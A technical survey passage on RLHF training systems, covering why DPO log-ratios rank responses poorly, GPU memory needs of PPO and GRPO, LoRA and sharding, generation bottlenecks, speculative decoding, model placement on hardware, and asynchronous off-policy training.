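Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that a policy's log-ratios often rank responses less accurately than a separate reward model, but dispute the reason. They prove that a policy can learn to rank responses with its log-ratios without learning to generate correct ones. The log-ratios can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the policy's chance of generating a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=\beta$, a model that generates a correct response once in a million attempts could learn to rank them all correctly and still generate a correct one fewer than three times in a million.

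An experiment confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model's log-ratios picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. Yet the first model never produced a valid route itself.

Razin and colleagues instead blame a reliance on superficial cues. Raising the log-ratio of one response can leave the log-ratio of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it, because the paraphrase has different tokens. A separate reward model relies more on the network's internal representation of the text, which paraphrases tend to share. In tests with six language models, the log-ratios performed worse than separate reward models on paraphrased and translated responses, but as well or better when the subject changed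 to math or code.

This undermines the claim that DPO ranks poorly because it has to learn the harder task of writing responses. But it doesn't make the RL stage redundant, because the Hamiltonian example shows that offline training can produce a model that recognizes good responses but can't write them, and online training is meant to close that gap.

#### Where the difference exists

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tests whether a model can pick a response from several of its own that is better than its average one. When the model's own judgments were used as the reward for creative writing, human evaluators preferred the resulting policy to Qwen3-4B 70.5% of the time. The ability to pick a better response is a weaker condition than the one Swamy and colleagues need, since a model can choose well among its own drafts even if the reward is not a simpler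 function than the policy.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to judge its own responses with only limited success, and using it as the reward model did not improve the policy. This suggests that the reward model has to be more capable than the policy. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that, for factual knowledge, judging an answer is easier than producing one only at certain levels of exposure to the facts in training.

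Theoretical work on supervised learning from demonstrations also supports this. According to *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), Setlur and colleagues showed that when correct solutions vary widely, the shortfall from imitating $n$ of them shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt n$, while a method that learns a verifier can achieve $1/n$. With a hundred times more data, the first shortfall would fall by a factor of 10 at best and the second by a factor of 100.

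Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, such as multi-turn conversations or tool use. Their experiments cover only short summaries.

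## The memory that a training run needs

Online training takes much more memory than supervised fine-tuning because it uses several large models in the same run. Standard deep RL rarely has this problem. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, trained agents on Atari games and 3D mazes, and the larger of their two networks had 1.6 million parameters. With everything that training adds, a network of that size takes up about 26 MB. The agent in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which beat the world champions, had over 150 million parameters and would need about 2.4 GB. Either would fit easily on one of the 80 GB graphics processors (GPUs) used in most of the experiments below.

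### What each model has to store

RLHF with PPO normally uses four language models. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HybridFlow*, list what each one keeps in GPU memory:

| Model | Job during RL | Contents of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes responses and learns from them | Parameters, gradients, optimizer states |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come, and learns | Parameters, gradients, optimizer states |
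| Reward model | Scores finished responses | Parameters |
| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | Parameters |

The two trained models take much more memory than the two frozen ones because of their optimizer states. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient for every parameter. Most training also uses mixed precision, in which the network computes with 16-bit numbers while the optimizer updates a 32-bit copy of the parameters. The copy is necessary because a weight of 0.02 in the common 16-bit format fp16 can only change in steps of about 0.000015, so rounding would erase an update of 0.000001.

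Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, add up the bytes for each parameter:

- 2 for the 16-bit parameter
- 2 for its 16-bit gradient
- 4 for the 32-bit copy
- 4 for the average gradient
- 4 for the average squared gradient

The total is 16 bytes per parameter, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this figure. A frozen model needs only the first 2 bytes. If each model has 7 billion parameters, the policy and the value model take 112 GB each, and the frozen reward and reference models take 14 GB each.

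| Models in the run | 7 billion parameters each | 70 billion parameters each | 80 GB GPUs for the 70-billion case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 252 GB | 2,520 GB | 32 |
| No value model | 140 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| No value model or learned reward | 126 GB | 1,260 GB | 16 |
| Policy only | 112 GB | 1,120 GB | 14 |

Dropping the value model saves eight times as much memory as dropping either the reward model or the reference model. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but all of them count toward the memory needed for training. A mixture-of-experts policy with 235 billion parameters would need 3,760 GB by itself.

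The models need not all be the same size. In *DeepSpeed-Chat*, Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) paired a policy of 66 billion parameters with a reward model of 350 million. If the value model starts as a copy of that reward model, the run needs about 1,190 GB, compared with 2,380 GB if every model had 66 billion parameters. But the policy can exploit a smaller reward model sooner, since Gao and colleagues found that small reward models withstand less optimization. The value and reward models can also be larger than the policy. Sheng and colleagues mention pairing a policy of 7 billion parameters with value and reward models of 70 billion, which brings the total to 1,386 GB.

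### Activations

Training also stores activations, the intermediate results used to compute gradients. The memory they take grows with the amount of text in a batch. Rajbhandari and colleagues give the example of a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens. Its parameters, gradients and optimizer states take 24 GB, but its activations take about 60 GB. The program can discard most activations and recompute them later. This reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation.

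By the count in the table, PPO needs 2.25 times as much memory as supervised fine-tuning of the policy alone. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) put the ratio at more than three. They did not run PPO with full fine-tuning because it required too many resources.

### The KV cache

Generation needs memory of a different kind. In each layer of a language model, the attention mechanism relates the newest token to all earlier ones through two vectors for each earlier token, called its key and its value. (This value has nothing to do with the value of a state in RL.) The KV cache stores these vectors so that the model does not recompute them for every new token. Its size per token is

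$$2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head size}\times\text{bytes per number}$$

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. The heads are parts of a layer that each store their own keys and values. With 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, this gives

$$2\times32\times8\times128\times2=131{,}072\text{ bytes}\approx0.13\text{ MB}$$

A response of 8,192 tokens then takes about 1.1 GB, and 512 such responses would take about 550 GB if the GPUs held all of them at once. That is more than twice the 252 GB that four models of 7 billion parameters take. With 32 key-value heads instead of 8, the responses would take 2,200 GB.

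The GPUs need not hold all of them at once. A GPU with 60 GB to spare has room for about 55 full-length responses and can start another whenever one ends. A shortage of cache memory therefore mostly slows the run, whereas a shortage of memory for the models prevents it. The policy update does not use the cache, so that space can hold gradients and activations once generation is over. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source RL libraries, reports that one library either moves the cache to the computer's main memory before training or discards it.

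### Sharding and offloading

In ordinary data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. Eight GPUs would then store eight identical sets of optimizer states. ZeRO, the method of Rajbhandari and colleagues, divides the stored data among the GPUs instead, which is called sharding. It has three stages, shown here for a trained model of 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs:

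| What the GPUs divide among themselves | Memory per GPU | Extra communication |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 112 GB | – |
| Optimizer states | 38.5 GB | None |
| Optimizer states and gradients | 26.3 GB | None |
| Optimizer states, gradients and parameters | 14 GB | 50% |

The last stage needs more communication because each GPU has to collect a layer's parameters from the others before it can use that layer. With all four models fully sharded, each of the eight GPUs would hold 31.5 GB. Sharding removes duplicates, but the GPUs together still need the full 252 GB.

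Splitting the parameters across GPUs and collecting each layer when it is needed suits training better than generation. A training pass collects each layer's parameters once for a large batch of tokens, but generation would have to collect them again for every new token. Yao and colleagues therefore switch to tensor parallelism for generation, in which each GPU keeps a fixed part of every layer and the GPUs exchange results instead of parameters. This exchange is fast only between GPUs in the same machine. When Rajbhandari and colleagues divided the layers of a 40-billion-parameter model across two machines in 2019, the GPUs ran at less than 5% of their maximum speed.

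Offloading moves data from the GPU to the computer's main memory, which is cheaper and usually larger. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) keeps the 32-bit parameters and Adam's two averages in main memory and applies the updates on the CPU. This removes 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter from the GPU, or 84 of the 112 GB for a model of 7 billion parameters. But the connection between the two memories is slow, and Rajbhandari and colleagues cite earlier offloading methods that spent up to half of the training time on transfers. *ZeRO-Offload* avoids part of the delay by starting the next batch on the GPU while the CPU is still applying the previous update, so the GPU uses parameters that are one update old.

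Offloading is easier in RLHF because its models are used at different times. The reward and reference models are idle while the policy is generating text or being updated, so they can be kept in main memory. Loading a frozen 14 GB model over a 25 GB/s connection takes about 0.6 seconds, which is little if each round of generation lasts minutes.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of the optimizer's memory by training very few parameters. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that an input $h$ produces

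$$\Big(W+\frac{\alpha}{k}BA\Big)h$$

where $A$ has only $k$ rows, $B$ has only $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$, which together form the adapter. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of $k=8$, that means 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) used LoRA for PPO with a learned reward and a LLaMA model of 7 billion parameters. Only 16.7 million parameters were trained, about 0.2% of the model, and their gradients and optimizer states need less than 0.3 GB. The run fitted on two GPUs instead of the eight that full fine-tuning had required. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the LoRA model's responses to those of an older OpenAI model 47.5% of the time, compared with 46.7% for a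 public model trained by full fine-tuning. The LoRA runs were longer, so the small lead is weak evidence about which method is better, but the hardware saving did not visibly harm the results.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* goes further and finds that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in RL, even at small ranks. The paper attributes this to RL requiring very little capacity. A verifiable reward of 0 or 1, for example, carries at most one bit of information per response, so a million responses carry at most a million bits, far less than 16.7 million parameters can store. The paper also finds that adapting only the attention layers, as Sun and colleagues did, works worse than adapting the other layers too, even with the same number of trainable parameters.

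#### One backbone for several roles

With LoRA, four separate 7-billion-parameter models still take 56 GB, because each has its own frozen copy of the weights. Two copies are enough if the policy shares one with the reference model and the value model shares the other with the reward model. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so switching off its adapter gives the reference model. Switching off the value model's adapter likewise gives the reward model it started from.

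Santacroce and colleagues reduced this to one copy with Hydra-PPO. They first trained a single network to write text and predict preferences, then gave it one adapter for the policy and another for the value model. They also tried sharing one adapter between the two roles. The memory and speed figures below are for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The win rates are against the other methods tested, judged by GPT-4 and averaged over several datasets.

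| Method | Copies of the weights | Model memory per GPU | Seconds per sample | Win rate, 7 billion | Win rate, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with separate models | 4 | 53.2 GB | 18.8 | 50.7% | 56.6% |
| Hydra, two adapters | 1 | 15.9 GB | 6.5 | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Hydra, one adapter | 1 | 14.3 GB | 5.0 | 46.5% | 47.5% |

The speedup comes mainly from using the freed memory for batches of four samples instead of one. Sharing the backbone improved the larger model's results and worsened the smaller one's. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that a small network lacks the capacity for both jobs. Sharing the adapter as well saved only 1.6 GB more and left the larger model worse than before PPO. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a similar arrangement, with one frozen model and an adapter for each of the other three roles, for models of up to 29 billion parameters.

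Sun and colleagues also removed the KL penalty without lowering the win rate, and they suggest that LoRA keeps the policy close to its starting point. They lacked the hardware to test full fine-tuning without the penalty, so the cause remains uncertain. With a shared backbone, removing the penalty saves a forward pass but hardly any memory, because the reference model has no separate weights.

#### Smaller weight transfers

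Many systems generate responses on separate GPUs, which need the new weights after each update. For a model with 7 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, a full transfer is 14 GB. If the generating GPUs already hold the frozen weights, only the LoRA adapter has to be sent. At rank 32 the adapter is about 50 MB, which Hugging Face says takes under a millisecond to transfer, compared with 100 to 500 milliseconds for the full weights. Most of the surveyed libraries that support LoRA can send the adapter alone. This is harder for mixture-of-experts models, where each expert may have its own adapter and the program has to gather them from many GPUs before sending them.

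### Lower precision

Storing numbers in fewer bits also saves memory, but the amount saved depends on which numbers are shortened. Using 8 bits per parameter would shrink the two frozen models of 7 billion parameters from 28 GB to 14 GB, a saving of only 6% of the 252 GB. Storing Adam's two averages in 8 bits instead of 32 would save 42 GB for each trained model, and an 8-bit KV cache would halve the 550 GB in the earlier example.

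Lower precision combines well with LoRA because the frozen weights account for most of the model memory in a LoRA run. QLoRA, which Google's library Tunix supports, stores these weights in 4 bits each and trains the adapters at higher precision. The frozen weights of a 7-billion-parameter model then take 3.5 GB.

Lower precision introduces rounding error, and its effect depends on the model's role. An error in the reference model changes the distribution that the KL penalty compares the policy against. If only the copy that generates responses has lower precision, the responses come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained.

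### How memory influenced the choice of algorithm

*DeepSeekMath* dropped the value model in GRPO partly to save memory. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) repeats this argument and acknowledges that PPO can do about as well as GRPO when tuned carefully. It still prefers GRPO for large models because PPO needs a value model and extra tuning runs. Earlier, in 2023, Santacroce and colleagues had attributed the development of DPO and similar methods to PPO's complexity and high cost. DPO also needs no KV cache, and because its dataset is fixed, a developer can compute the reference probabilities in advance and then unload the reference model.

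GRPO does without a value model but needs several responses to each prompt. A batch of 64 prompts with eight responses each produces 512 responses, whereas PPO could use 64. If all are 8,192 tokens long, the full cache grows from 69 GB to 550 GB. But the GPUs can generate the responses in several rounds, holding only part of the cache at a time, while the 112 GB for a value model has to be available somewhere throughout the run. GRPO therefore reduces the fixed memory requirement but takes longer to generate responses. Developers can avoid the extra generation time by using fewer prompts per batch, as VAPO did.

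Saving memory is a much weaker reason to drop the value model when training uses LoRA. On a shared backbone, a value model adds an adapter and a small output layer, which together take well under 1 GB of model memory instead of 112 GB. It still needs activations and computation, and it is just as hard to train accurately. A laboratory with thousands of GPUs can also run the full-size version if the results justify it, as they may for long tasks. For everyone else, Hugging Face estimates that dropping the value model frees about half of the training memory, enough for larger batches or for running generation on the same GPUs.

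## Generation time and the placement of models on hardware

Once the models fit in memory, how long an RLHF run takes depends mostly on how fast the policy generates responses. In much of classic deep RL, the environment was the slow part. The policy was a small network that picked an action in one quick pass, while the simulator computed the physics of a robot or the next frame of a game. *EnvPool* (2022) calls running the environments "often the slowest part of the whole system" and raises the speed to a million Atari frames per second on a high-end machine.

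With a language model, choosing an action takes longer than running the environment. The environment only appends a token to the text, which takes almost no time, but choosing that token requires a pass through billions of parameters. Hugging Face puts the total output of a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100, an NVIDIA GPU with 80 GB of memory, at about 6,300 tokens per second when it generates many responses in parallel.

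### Why generation is slow

A language model has to write its tokens in order, because each one depends on those before it. For every token, the GPU reads all the weights from its main memory, since its fast on-chip caches hold only tens of megabytes. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) counts about 14.2 GB of reading per token for a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights. According to NVIDIA, the faster version of the H100 reads 3.35 TB per second. If we round the model to 14 GB, the minimum time per token is

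$$\frac{14\text{ GB}}{3{,}350\text{ GB/s}}\approx4.2\text{ ms}$$

so a response of 8,192 tokens takes at least 34 seconds. The real time is longer. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* also counts arithmetic, communication between GPUs and fixed delays such as the time to launch each operation.

Arithmetic accounts for very little of this time. As *How fast can an LLM go?* explains, a forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, or 14 billion for this model. An H100 can perform up to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second on ordinary matrices, so the arithmetic for one token takes about 14 microseconds. A GPU generating a single response uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

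Generating many responses at once makes better use of the GPU, because it can read the weights once and produce a token for each response. In principle, about 300 responses could share each read before arithmetic became the limit. But each response has its own KV cache, which the GPU must also store and read. If 55 responses fit in memory, as in the earlier example, and are half written on average, their caches add about 30 GB of reading to every step. Each step then takes at least 13 ms, and the GPU produces at most 4,200 tokens per second, compared with 240 for a single response.

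Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. That is three times as many as generation, but because the responses already exist, the GPU can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. Training on 512 responses of 8,192 tokens each, or 4.2 million tokens, would take about 7 minutes of GPU time at 40% of the H100's peak speed. Generating them at 6,300 tokens per second takes 11 minutes and uses 9% of the peak.

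Hugging Face's 2026 table gives the generation time for 512 responses on one H100:

| Tokens per response | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 8,000 | 11 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 32,000 | 45 minutes | 3.7 hours |

Hugging Face calculated these times from benchmark speeds of about 6,300 and 1,200 tokens per second, not from a training run. The longest responses would probably take longer than calculated, because their caches are larger and fewer of them fit in memory at once. Eight GPUs would cut the 3.7 hours to about 28 minutes, but that is the wait before a single round of training.

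### Generation's share of the run

*RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that generation takes more than 68.4% of total time in RLHF with all four models. Its experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs and allowed at most 2,048 tokens per response.

Generation takes a similar share of the time in runs with verifiable rewards. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on math with GRPO and 32 GPUs. Generation took 72% of each step for a model that already reasoned at length and 66% for a base model. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured 49% on a workload with fairly short responses and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. It also cites earlier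 measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for very long outputs, over 90%.

Sheng and colleagues report a lower figure for HybridFlow, 58.9%, but it covers the policy's generation and training together. Every response in their experiments had exactly 1,024 tokens, and the run also trained a value model.

### The wait for the longest response

In synchronous training, an update starts only after the whole batch is complete, so the longest response determines how long the update must wait. Response lengths vary widely even in ordinary conversation. In a collection of a million chats with language models, Wang and colleagues found a median response of 378 tokens, while one in twenty had more than 1,373. Reasoning widens the range further. In *APRIL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled solutions to math problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. More than half ended within a few thousand tokens,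 but some ran almost to the limit.

As the short responses finish, the GPU generates fewer tokens each time it reads the model's weights. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, a copy of the model with 24 unfinished responses produced 1,453 tokens per second, while another copy with one response left produced 103. Moving five responses from the first copy to the second raised their combined rate from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens per second.

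Adding more copies of the model doesn't speed up the longest response, because the model still has to generate its tokens one after another. Splitting one copy's weights over several GPUs does speed it up, because each GPU reads only part of the weights, but the GPUs have to exchange results in every layer. Heddle, a system in the survey by Gholipour and colleagues, splits the weights over more GPUs for responses it predicts will be long than for short ones.

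### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the GPU's idle arithmetic capacity to produce several tokens each time the weights are read. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the policy checks them all in a single pass, as it would process existing text.

The check preserves the policy's probabilities exactly. If the draft model gives a proposed token probability $q$ and the policy gives it probability $p$, the program accepts the token with probability $\min(1,p/q)$. If it rejects the token, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement in proportion to $\max(0,p-q)$ over the vocabulary. For example, suppose the policy gives "a" and "b" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. When the draft model proposes "a", the program accepts it with probability $0.6/0.8=0.75$ and otherwise writes "b". The final probability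 of "a" is $0.8\times0.75=0.6$, which matches the policy. RL can therefore treat the responses as ordinary samples from the policy.

Iso and colleagues timed an average training step for the model that already reasoned at length, with drafts of three tokens:

| Stage | Ordinary generation | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 133.6 s | 87.0 s |
| Recomputing log-probabilities | 17.9 s | 18.1 s |
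| Training | 31.4 s | 30.5 s |
| Data and weight transfer | 2.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Whole step | 185.3 s | 137.4 s |

Speculative decoding made generation 1.5 times as fast, but the whole step only 1.35 times as fast, because the other stages took as long as before. Even instant generation would make the step only 3.6 times as fast. For the base model, generation became 1.8 times as fast and the whole step 1.41 times as fast. In both cases, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose along almost the same curve with and without speculative decoding.

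Each check yielded 2.77 tokens on average, so the 1.5-fold speedup means each round of drafting and checking took about 1.8 times as long as an ordinary step. That extra time can cancel the benefit. With drafts of five tokens, more tokens passed each check, but generation was slower than without drafting. A simpler method that copies likely continuations from earlier text yielded 2.05 tokens per check and nearly doubled the generation time, to 262.9 seconds.

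Drafting is harder in RL than in a chatbot, partly because the policy changes with every update. A fixed draft model therefore matches the policy less well over time, as *EfficientRollout* (2026) points out. That system drafts with a version of the policy itself and cuts generation time by up to 24.2% and total time by up to 15.6%. Iso and colleagues found that the choice of training data for the draft model mattered more than updating it during the run. A draft model trained on general chat sped up generation 1.19-fold, or 1.26-fold with updating. One trained on responses to the RL training prompts sped it up 1.53-fold without updating.

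The batch also shrinks during generation. The hardware has little spare compute for checking draft tokens while the batch is full, but plenty when only the last few responses remain. RLHFSpec therefore changes the number of draft tokens as responses finish. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ordinary speculative decoding made generation 1.18 times as fast, adjusting the number of draft tokens raised this to 1.95, and moving responses between copies of the model raised it to 2.32. Averaged over several settings, the whole RLHF run was 1.47 times as fast on chat prompts and 1.42 times as fast on GSM8K as with verl, the system they built on.

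RL training usually reuses the same prompts, which also gives it a source of drafts that a chatbot lacks. *NgramRL* (2026) drafts from recent responses to the same prompt, without a separate draft model, and gets 3.6 to 7.8 tokens per check once it has stored enough responses. Iso and colleagues' results give a reason not to treat such counts as speedups. In a larger production setting, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports that generation became about twice as fast and the whole RL run 1.7 times as fast. If its stages ran strictly in turn, these figures would imply that generation took about 82% of the run time before the speedup.

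### Partial rollouts and skipped prompts

APRIL shortens the wait by starting more responses than it needs. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, each step used 256 responses and went as follows:

1. The policy started 512 responses.
2. When 256 were complete, the program stopped the rest and stored what they contained.
3. Training updated the policy on the complete responses.
4. In the next step, the updated policy continued the stored responses before starting new ones.

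On math problems with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, generation throughput rose by 24% to 44% with GRPO but by only 8% to 11% with DAPO. Accuracy usually followed nearly the same curve as before and sometimes ended higher.

The drawback is that a resumed response comes partly from an older policy. About 40% of the tokens in a typical step were carried over from the step before, although no response was generated by more than five versions of the policy. The program also has to rebuild the KV cache of a resumed response, since the cache is valid only for the weights that produced it.

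Some systems throw the unfinished responses away. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes a run on programming tasks that discarded 60% of the responses it started. Discarding responses wastes work and can bias training toward short ones, because those are the most likely to finish in time. APRIL delays long responses but eventually uses them.

Another way to save time is to skip prompts whose responses would all earn the same reward, because GRPO learns nothing from them. In another of Chen, Cheang and Patel's runs, the model got 55% of the problems right every time it attempted them. GRESO, which Gholipour and colleagues cover in their survey, uses past rewards to identify such prompts in advance. It needed less than a third as many rollouts and made training twice as fast.

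These gains don't simply multiply, because several of the methods recover the same idle time. They are also hard to compare, because only 12 of the 80 methods in the survey have reported results showing both faster execution and more learning from the same amount of generation.

### Shared or separate devices

The four models in a PPO run can share the same GPUs, or each can have its own. Sharing lets every stage use all the GPUs, but the models must run one at a time. With separate GPUs, the policy and the value model can train in parallel, but the value model's GPUs sit idle while the policy generates responses, because there is nothing yet to evaluate.

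There are 15 ways to group four models, from all together to all apart. HybridFlow estimates the running time of each grouping with a simulator and picks the fastest. This search takes at most half an hour before a run. In the PPO experiments by Sheng and colleagues, having the models share GPUs worked best on 16 to 64 GPUs. On larger clusters, the same batch gave each GPU too little work, and running the models on separate GPUs was often faster. For models of 13 billion parameters on 128 GPUs, the best plan used 64 GPUs for the policy, 32 for the value model and 16 each for the reward and reference models.

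#### Two ways to split the policy

Training and generation work best with different arrangements of the policy's weights, even when both run on the same GPUs. Training often splits the model across many GPUs to make room for gradients and optimizer states. During generation, splitting it that finely leaves each GPU with little computation per token and a lot of communication, so it is usually faster to run several copies of the model, each on a few GPUs with its own share of the prompts.

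Sheng and colleagues tested this on 16 GPUs, with each copy of the policy divided among eight during training. Dividing a 7-billion-parameter policy among only two GPUs for generation cut generation time by 60.3%. For a 13-billion-parameter policy, four GPUs per copy worked best and cut generation time by 36.4%. Using even fewer GPUs per copy didn't help, because each GPU then had to hold a larger KV cache.

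Switching between these arrangements is called resharding. Suppose eight GPUs each hold an eighth of a 14 GB model, or 1.75 GB, and generation needs four copies, each split across two GPUs. Each GPU then needs half the model, or 7 GB, so it must receive 5.25 GB from the others. DeepSpeed-Chat, Yao and colleagues' system, instead collects the whole model on every GPU and then discards what that GPU doesn't need. In this example, each GPU would receive 12.25 GB and need room for all 14 GB.

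HybridFlow avoids this by choosing which GPU gets which half. When four GPUs each hold a quarter of the model, an obvious arrangement gives the first half to GPUs 1 and 3 and the second half to GPUs 2 and 4. GPU 2 then has to store the second quarter separately until training resumes, because that quarter is not in its new half. HybridFlow instead gives the first half to GPUs 1 and 2 and the second half to GPUs 3 and 4, so every GPU can reuse the quarter it already has.

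#### Moving weights between devices

Sending the updated weights to separate GPUs for generation is slow with large models. A policy of 70 billion parameters requires moving 140 GB per iteration, which takes up to 36.4% of the iteration's time, according to Sheng and colleagues. The machines in their cluster had 25 GB/s connections, which can carry 140 GB in 5.6 seconds. Older systems took much longer because they collected the parameters layer by layer to avoid running out of memory. By keeping training and generation on the same GPUs, HybridFlow shortened the switch between them by up to 78 seconds for 70-billion-parameter models, from about 88 seconds to 10.

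Later systems have made the transfer faster. In the runs by Iso and colleagues with 8-billion-parameter models, preparing the generation program, including the transfer of new weights, took about 2 seconds out of 185. Gholipour and colleagues describe a method that sends only the weights that have changed, fewer than 2% per step, and makes transfers about seven times as fast. The share is probably this small because most updates are too small to change a weight stored as a 16-bit number.

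### Why older RL frameworks did not fit

RLlib, a widely used library for standard RL, has one central program that controls every process step by step. This makes algorithms easy to write, and it works well for the networks RLlib was designed for, which are at most a few hundred megabytes and fit on one device. But a large language model is itself a distributed program, with up to billions of operations spread over many GPUs, and sending each instruction from a central program would take too long.

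The first RLHF systems ran a separate control program on every GPU, as systems for pretraining do. This design is fast, but it mixes the code that runs each model with the code that sends data to the others, so changing the algorithm means rewriting much of the system.

HybridFlow combines the two designs. A central program controls which model runs next and where its results go, while local programs on the GPUs run the individual models. The central program needs only a few instructions per iteration. The main loop of PPO takes eight lines of code in HybridFlow. To switch to ReMax, a developer adds one call to generate the extra response that ReMax uses as a baseline and removes the lines for the value model.

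Sheng and colleagues compared HybridFlow with three earlier systems on up to 128 A100 GPUs, using Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how many times as many tokens per second HybridFlow processed with PPO:

| Compared with | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF | 3.25 | 5.93 |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 3.67 | 7.84 |
| NeMo-Aligner | 12.52 | 20.57 |

HybridFlow's speed advantage ranged from 1.53 to 20.57 times across all the algorithms tested. The low end comes from a comparison with OpenRLHF, the fastest of the three other systems in that setting, using ReMax and 7-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs. The high end comes from a comparison with NeMo-Aligner, which had no KV cache at the time and spent up to 81.2% of each iteration on generation, so it is little evidence of the merits of HybridFlow's design. All the systems generated responses of exactly 1,024 tokens,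 which made the comparison fair but removed the wait for the longest response. The results therefore don't show how much faster HybridFlow would be on reasoning tasks, where response lengths vary.

### Dividing GPUs between generation and training

The most practical placement has since changed because responses have grown longer. All 16 libraries in Hugging Face's survey can put generation and training on separate GPUs, mainly so that the two can run at the same time. Developers then have to decide how many GPUs to give each.

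Chen, Cheang and Patel measured this balance in runs with verifiable rewards on programming tasks, where tools add further delays. One run of a 235-billion-parameter model used 192 GPUs for generation and 64 for training. The training side could process 2.75 responses per second but received only 1.95, so it was idle 30% of the time. If generation speed grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, generation would need about 270 GPUs to keep up. In a run that gave each side 128 GPUs, the training side was idle 74% of the time, partly because the system discarded every group whose responses were all correct.

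The best division of GPUs between generation and training also changes during a run. As a policy learns to reason for longer, generation slows down, and a split that was balanced at the start leaves the training GPUs increasingly idle. In a third run, between 3% and 8% of the responses reached the 128,000-token limit, and one slow response took about two hours.

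## Training on samples from an older or slightly different policy

One slow response can hold up training for two hours. Asynchronous training avoids this delay by continuing with the responses that are already complete. Some GPUs generate text continuously while others update the policy, so neither group has to wait for the other. However, the policy has usually changed by the time the trainer uses a response, so training is no longer strictly on-policy.

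### Actors and learners in standard RL

This problem arose in standard RL years earlier. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) ran many copies of an agent on one machine, each in its own thread and with its own copy of the environment. Every few steps, each thread computed a gradient and applied it to the shared parameters without waiting for the others. Their best algorithm, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), beat the previous best results on Atari in half the training time, using a CPU instead of a GPU.

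A3C's threads also made training more stable. Successive moments of one game are very similar, so the updates they produce are correlated. Deep Q-learning avoids this with its replay store, which requires an off-policy algorithm. A3C's threads are in different parts of the game at any given time, which makes their combined updates less correlated and works with on-policy algorithms too.

In A3C, the gradients can be out of date, because other threads may change the parameters while one thread is still computing. IMPALA, the system of Espeholt and colleagues, sends rollouts instead of gradients:

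1. Each actor copies the latest policy and runs it for a fixed number of steps.
2. It puts the states, actions, rewards and action probabilities in a queue.
3. A learner on a GPU takes batches from the queue and updates the policy and the value model.
4. The actor fetches the new parameters before it starts its next rollout.

This design avoids waiting for the slowest simulator. A system that synchronized its environments after every step processed 13,000 frames per second on one task, but only 5,500 on another with slow restarts and episodes of varying length. With the same number of processors, IMPALA reached 21,000 and 24,000 on the same two tasks, respectively. With 500 CPUs and one GPU, it reached 250,000 frames per second.

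The cost is that the learner may be several updates ahead of the policy $\mu$ that produced a rollout. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample by its importance ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[f(a)]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\,f(a)\right]$$

Suppose the old policy picked "a" and "b" equally often and the current one picks "a" 90% of the time. Weighting each sampled "a" by 1.8 and each "b" by 0.2, the ratios of the current probabilities to the old ones, gives the right average for the current policy. However, a few samples with very large ratios can dominate a batch.

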